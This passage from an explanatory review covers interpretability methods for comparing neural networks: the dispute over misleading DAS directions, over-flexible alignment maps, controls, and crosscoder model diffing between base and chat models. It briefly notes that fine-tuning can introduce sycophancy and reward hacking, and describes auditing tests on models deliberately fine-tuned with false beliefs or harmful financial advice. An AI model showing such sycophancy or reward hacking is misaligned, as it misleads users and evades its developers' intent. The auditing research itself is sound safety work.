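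This direction would pass a probing test and an ablation test as well as an interchange test, although the network never uses h₁ or h₂ to produce its output. A probe along the direction recovers x perfectly, and ablating the direction changes the output from x to 0 because it changes h₂ to −x/2.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to a person whose name is missing, so the right answer is "Mary". To find the right name, the model uses a signal about which of the two names came first. Using DAS, they found a direction for this signal in the hidden activations of a feed-forward block, although earlier work had found that this block contributed little to the task. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed.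 At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

| Activity replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing one direction in the block had a much larger effect than replacing everything in it, which is a clear warning sign. Removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero also eliminated most of the effect. Blocks like this have many directions that cannot affect their output. This one has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output.

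Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject good directions. When they apply the test to h₃ in the three-activation network, only 20% of the effect remains, even though h₃ carries x.

This figure depends on scaling. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues swapped along the shortened version. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect. Doing the same to the misleading direction also restores the full effect, because only one direction in this network can affect the output. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two in this example, which weakens its use there for either side.

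Their objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. They regard a swap that changes only 4% of the answers as a failure to find anything, not as a convincing result that turned out to be false. They also point out that the measure of preference can exaggerate small changes. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a swap lowers it to 50.25%, half of the preference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part matters if swapping it removes nearly half of the preference, even if that swap alone rarely changes the answer.

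The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues, using DAS themselves, also found the signal in the residual stream, where swaps changed about 70% of the answers. They found hardly any of it in the feed-forward block. A swap between two networks can likewise change the receiver's behaviour as predicted without showing that the networks share a feature. Grant acknowledges that Model Alignment Search cannot guarantee that the shared subspace excludes such activity.

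### Maps that can align almost anything

All the maps described so far are linear, but a network might store a variable in a way that only a more flexible map can capture. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on flexibility, DAS can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and that, for any required output, each layer has some activation vector that produces it.

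An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the exact input from the activations and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can return an activation vector that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The alignment is then perfect, but the map is performing the computation instead of the network.

In practice, flexible maps also aligned networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the same kind of sentence about two people. A map made of eight trained layers reached essentially 100% accuracy even for models with random weights. Flexible maps could also align the two smallest models, which never learned the task, with an algorithm that solves it. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in a fully trained model that had learned the task.

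The flexibility of the map can also change which layers seem to represent a variable. In the equality network, the accuracy of linear maps fell sharply by the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer represents the two equalities separately there. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

Restricting maps to rotations helps, but they can still find accidental alignments in a large enough network. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed the equality task at chance level. DAS could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but accuracy increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

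Even a perfect score does not solve the non-identifiability problem described earlier. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that many algorithms can fit the same network, so two networks that both fit one algorithm may still solve the task differently. If researchers allow unlimited flexibility in fitting each network to the same algorithm, they learn hardly anything about what the networks share.

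### Controls for swaps and transferred directions

To detect whether a map has memorized its training examples, researchers should test it on different content, not just on new combinations of the old content. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible maps failed. Wu and colleagues similarly criticize an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just make the model repeat one answer.

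Untrained networks can also help test whether a map is flexible enough to produce a match by itself. Researchers should fit them with the same kind of map, the same data and the same number of shared dimensions as the trained networks. Reporting results for several kinds of map also helps. If accuracy is high only with the most flexible one, the map probably contributes much of that accuracy, though the networks might instead store the variable in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide between these explanations.

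Dormant paths need a different control, because a direction that uses one can also work on new content. Researchers can compare the effect of swapping the direction with the effect of replacing the whole component that contains it, as in the GPT-2 experiment. They can also check whether the swap produces unnatural activity. In the three-activation network, h₂ is 2 after the swap but 0 on every real input. Balogh and Jelasity's detector for stitched activations could also be used for this check. An unusual value suggests a dormant path but doesn't prove one, since later layers may ignore it.

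For steering, a *random direction* with the same side effects serves the same purpose as the unrelated latents that Ognev and colleagues added. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards answering "I don't know". Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised the share that became "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction.

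The best way to keep a map from producing the tested behaviour itself is to fit the map without using that behaviour. DAS and Model Alignment Search train their rotations on the behaviour they then measure, even if they measure it on new examples. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps only to neutral text, so the maps could not have learned to produce truthful answers or positive reviews. However, this makes failure harder to interpret, because a map fitted to neutral text may miss a feature that both models share if that feature hardly varied in the text.

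## Claiming that a feature exists in only one model

The tests described so far mostly guard against finding a shared feature where there is none. Auditors often have the opposite concern and want to know what a new model has that the old one lacked. Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning, a shorter and more targeted round of training. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* points out that many troubling behaviours emerge at this stage, including sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended). If researchers could list the features that fine-tuning added, they could study those instead of examining the whole model again. They call this comparison *model diffing*. But the claim that a feature is new usually rests on a failed search for it in the old model, and a search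 can miss a feature that is there.

### The power to find a match

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real match. Suppose a neuron has a counterpart among the 98,304 neurons of another network, and their true correlation is 0.3. With 100 independent observations, the measured correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to stand out from the best chance match, so the power is only about 2%. With 1,000 observations, it has to exceed only 0.15, and the power is nearly 100%. Finding no match is therefore strong evidence against such a counterpart with 1,000 observations, but very weak evidence with 100.

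Even a powerful test can produce a misleading list of new features if most features are shared. Suppose fine-tuning adds 50 features to a model that has 5,000, and the test finds the counterparts of 95% of the old ones. It misses the other 250, so the list of unmatched features has 300 entries, and only one in six is new.

Separately trained SAEs do much worse than that. Under the strict rules described earlier, 58–70% of latents had no match in a second SAE trained on the same layer of the same model, so this standard would find large differences between a model and itself. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs converge to the same directions, but their proof assumes that both use the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss, and that training comes close to the best solution. If any of these assumptions fails, latents can remain unmatched even when the models share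 every feature.

The remedy is to plant known shared features and report how often the method finds them. For example, researchers can add a random direction in each model's activation space to the activations on the same small set of inputs, then run the whole analysis. The planted feature should be about as strong and as rare as the feature in question. If researchers plant 60 such features and the method finds them all, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such features. Planting features in only one model shows how often the method detects a real difference.

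### The same features in different mixtures

Because of superposition, comparing neurons directly can miss features that two networks share but mix differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how much this lowers the scores. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and a neuron in the other mixes n uncorrelated features equally, their correlation is

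1/√n

If a neuron mixes independent features equally, its correlation with a neuron that represents just one of them is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four, so a mixture of four would fail the cut-off that Gurnee and colleagues used for universal neurons. Neurons can also match badly when both networks mix the same number of features. If one network pairs features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best correlation between their neurons is 0.5, although both networks represent every feature. The finding that only 1–5% of GPT-2's neurons have close counterparts therefore doesn't show that the models share only 1–5% of their features.

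Longon and colleagues tested whether such mixtures arise in practice by training small networks to compress 64 rarely active features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two 32-neuron networks with different seeds represented nearly all the features, but almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. They then trained an SAE on each network and used a transport plan to compare the latents instead of the neurons. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks of that size had few features in common.

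They repeated the test on image classifiers. SAEs raised the score at both tested layers of a vision transformer and at a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it at a middle layer of ResNet50. The researchers suspect that the middle layer has less superposition, so the errors that SAEs introduce outweigh the benefit. The paper acknowledges that the increases could also come from SAEs constructing new representations, since nobody knows the true features of these classifiers.

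A linear map between the networks is more flexible than matching neurons, but it can't recover 64 separate features from 32 neurons either. Predicting one network's neurons generally worked better from the other network's SAE latents than from the other network's neurons, but predicting latents from latents mostly worked worse. So a neuron may lack a match because of superposition, and a latent may lack one because of the SAE.

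### How a crosscoder labels latents

A *crosscoder* avoids matching by learning one set of latents for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For a base model and a chat model, it works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at one layer.
2. For each latent, take a weighted sum of the activations of both models and set negative results to zero. This gives the latent a single activation f(x) for both models.
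3. Multiply f(x) by the latent's direction in the base model, d_base, and add up the results over all latents to reconstruct the base model's activations. Do the same with d_chat for the chat model.
4. Train the crosscoder to reduce both reconstruction errors while keeping most latents inactive. The original version does this with an *L1 penalty*, proportional to the sum of f(x) · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) over all latents.

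If a latent helps to reconstruct only one model, its direction in the other should shrink to nothing. The *relative decoder norm* measures this:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A crosscoder latent's relative norm difference is 0 if the latent contributes only to the base model, 0.5 if its decoder directions are equally long in both models, and 1 if it contributes only to the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) labels latents "chat-only" at 0.9 or above, "base-only" at 0.1 or below, and "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.9, the base direction is still a fifth as long as the chat direction.

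Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three obvious groups, one shared and one exclusive to each model, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents in each exclusive group. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposing directions. The researchers suspect that these latents represent old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

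The penalty helps to create the three clear groups, so they may not be three natural kinds of latent. Suppose a latent's two directions have lengths of 1 and 0.1. Deleting the short one lowers the sum of the lengths from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the same deletion would lower it only from 1.005 to 1. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes short directions toward zero much more strongly.

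### Shared latents that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can make a latent look chat-only even though the base model also has the feature.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and a latent for it always has an activation of 1. If its two directions have lengths c and b, training might minimize

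(1 − c)² + (0.2 − b)² + 0.4(c + b)

The best values are c = 0.8 and b = 0. The latent's relative norm is then 1, and the base model's share of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

The second is *latent decoupling*, in which other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. In the simplest case, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent replace one shared latent and are always active together. The L1 penalty is the same for two latents with one direction each as for one latent with two directions.

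To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues check how well a chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They look for the number β that minimizes

Σ‖β · f(x) · d_chat − y(x)‖²

where y(x) is the activity to explain and the sum runs over all inputs. They calculate β for the base model and for the chat model and divide the first by the second. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. When y(x) is what the other latents leave unexplained, a high ratio indicates shrinkage. When y(x) is the crosscoder's reconstruction, a high ratio indicates decoupling. The researchers count a latent as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second below 0.5.

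They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. An L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only, and most of them failed the test. They also found 109 pairs, each made up of one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so not all the pairs are duplicates. The two models may represent those concepts similarly but use them in different contexts.

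The fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK's limit on active latents. This limit does not directly penalise the lengths of the directions, and it favours one shared latent over two exclusive ones because two count more towards the limit. Most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, and none had a near-duplicate among the latents that were shared or weighted towards the base model. The L1 crosscoder also mislabelled latents in two Llama 3 models.

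A causal test supports the repair. The researchers added chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's. They split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms into a higher-ranked half and a lower-ranked half, and compared the two. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, and the lower-ranked half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked half.

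With all their latents, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap on those first tokens and 59% over whole responses. So the L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models, but its latents were badly labelled. Over whole responses, the crosscoders' reconstruction errors contained at least as much of the difference as their latents did. An auditor who finds no chat-only latent for a behaviour therefore cannot conclude that fine-tuning left it unchanged.

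### The bias towards shared latents

Crosscoders can also produce the opposite error. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain that a shared latent incurs twice the L1 penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, sharing the latent doubles the net benefit. A crosscoder with too few latents for all the features will therefore use most of them for shared features. In their simulations, the few exclusive latents then became active more often, apparently because each had to cover more to reduce the loss enough to be learned. In real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated things.

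BatchTopK has the same bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is favored over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. When they gave each model its own limit on active latents, they got more chat-only latents. But more of these showed decoupling, so the number of truly chat-specific latents did not increase.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) report what looks like a clear case of this bias in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They compared a small dense language model, which uses all its weights on every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its specialized parts. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder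 overestimates how much the models share.

But they had trained the two models separately from scratch, and angles between directions in separate activation spaces are meaningless without a map between the spaces. So the low cosines are not evidence of a mistake. The crosscoder may still have overestimated how much the models share, but checking this would require such a map or a comparison of the latents' effects.

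The same problem affects their repair, which forces some latents to have identical directions in both models. This is reasonable for a base model and its fine-tuned version, but not for two models with unrelated spaces. The repaired crosscoder found 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. These counts also depend on a loose cut-off. Chaudhari and colleagues call a latent exclusive to the dense model if its relative norm is at least 0.7. At that cut-off, its direction in the mixture of experts can still be 60% as long as its direction in the dense model.

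A difference in scale between the two models' activations can also shift such counts. Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat model's activations were larger than the base model's, which moved all the relative norms towards "chat-only". Researchers should therefore bring both models' activations to the same scale before comparing the norms of latents' directions.

### Reserving latents for each model

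One way to counter the bias is to reserve some latents for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) does this with a dedicated feature crosscoder, in which some latents can reconstruct only model A, others only model B, and the rest both. The reserved latents don't have to compete on how useful they are to both models.

The researchers tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one of two simulated models. They randomly transformed the concepts' directions in the second model so that shared concepts would point in different directions in the two models, as they do in separately trained networks. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. It also produced more false positives. Some were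 latents for shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, in which missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

The design prevents a reserved latent from having a direction in the other model, so its relative norm is not evidence that the feature exists in only one model. The researchers therefore used a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model then rated how similar the resulting behaviour was. More of the reserved latents than of a standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents got the highest score for exclusivity.

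This test also depends on finding a match, and a poor map between the models can prevent that. Sadeghi and Becker's steering directions lost up to 56% of their effect when moved this way, even though they represented concepts that all the models had. Interpreting a high exclusivity score therefore requires knowing how often directions that both models certainly share get the same score.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a reserved latent in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama that controls claims of American superiority. Steering with each latent had the expected effect in its own model. This is good evidence of what the latents do, but it doesn't show whether the other model has a weaker version. The standard crosscoder did find a broad version of the Qwen latent, with a less extreme relative norm.

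### Finding small changes from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes activations so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well without representing the change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Only the 80% of latents not designated as shared can contribute to this prediction. To make the differences larger, the training text includes responses that the two models wrote to ordinary prompts.

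The main test of Delta-Crosscoder used ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. A method succeeded on a model if any of its three latents with the most extreme relative norms controlled the peculiarity. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

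The older methods' failures, which the paper calls "false positives", are misses, so the test measures power. Ten successes are encouraging but are still consistent with a substantial miss rate, since a method with 74% power would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

To check for false positives, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The non-shared latents all had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false positives. But this was an easy test, because identical models have identical activations. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless text with different seeds would be a harder test.

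Steering the original models also complicates the idea that fine-tuning added these features. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly said no, but it said yes when the researchers added the latent's direction. The latents for harmful advice also produced misaligned answers in models without the harmful fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues infer that the capability was already present but normally inactive. The direction might instead work through a dormant path that the original model never uses. In either case, a latent can be exclusive to one model by its decoder norms and still affect both models.

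### When a study finds no new features

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) concludes that on-policy distillation creates no features and only changes how the student model uses those it already shares with the teacher. In this method, the student writes answers and learns from a stronger teacher's judgment of every token. For each of three teachers, the researchers trained BatchTopK crosscoders on the student before distillation, the student afterwards, and the teacher. They found no latent for which the distilled student had more than half of the total decoder norm. Over 98% of the frequently used latents changed how often they were active by less than 20%.

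The crosscoders may have had little power to detect a new feature. The student's activations before and after distillation differed by only 7–12% of their length, or roughly 0.5–1.4% of their squared length, so a crosscoder could have ignored the entire change and reconstructed the activations almost as well. In Kassem and colleagues' tests, ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders missed at least half of the known peculiarities. Yu and colleagues also read the student's latents separately before and after training, and found that every latent active at least ten times in one version was also active in the other. But this check can only detect features that the crosscoder has a latent for.

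They do have some evidence that their approach can find new features. They cite a study in which a similar crosscoder test found many latents specific to a model fine-tuned on another model's solutions. They also show that changes in the use of shared latents matter. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers before distillation makes distillation work better. The researchers measured how this extra step changed latent activity, then added those changes to a student that had skipped the step. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. Assigning the same changes to the wrong latents lowered it to 15.9%.

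These results make it plausible that distillation works largely through existing features, but they don't rule out small new ones. A better test would be to train a known peculiarity into the student, changing its activations no more than distillation did, and check whether the same crosscoder finds it.
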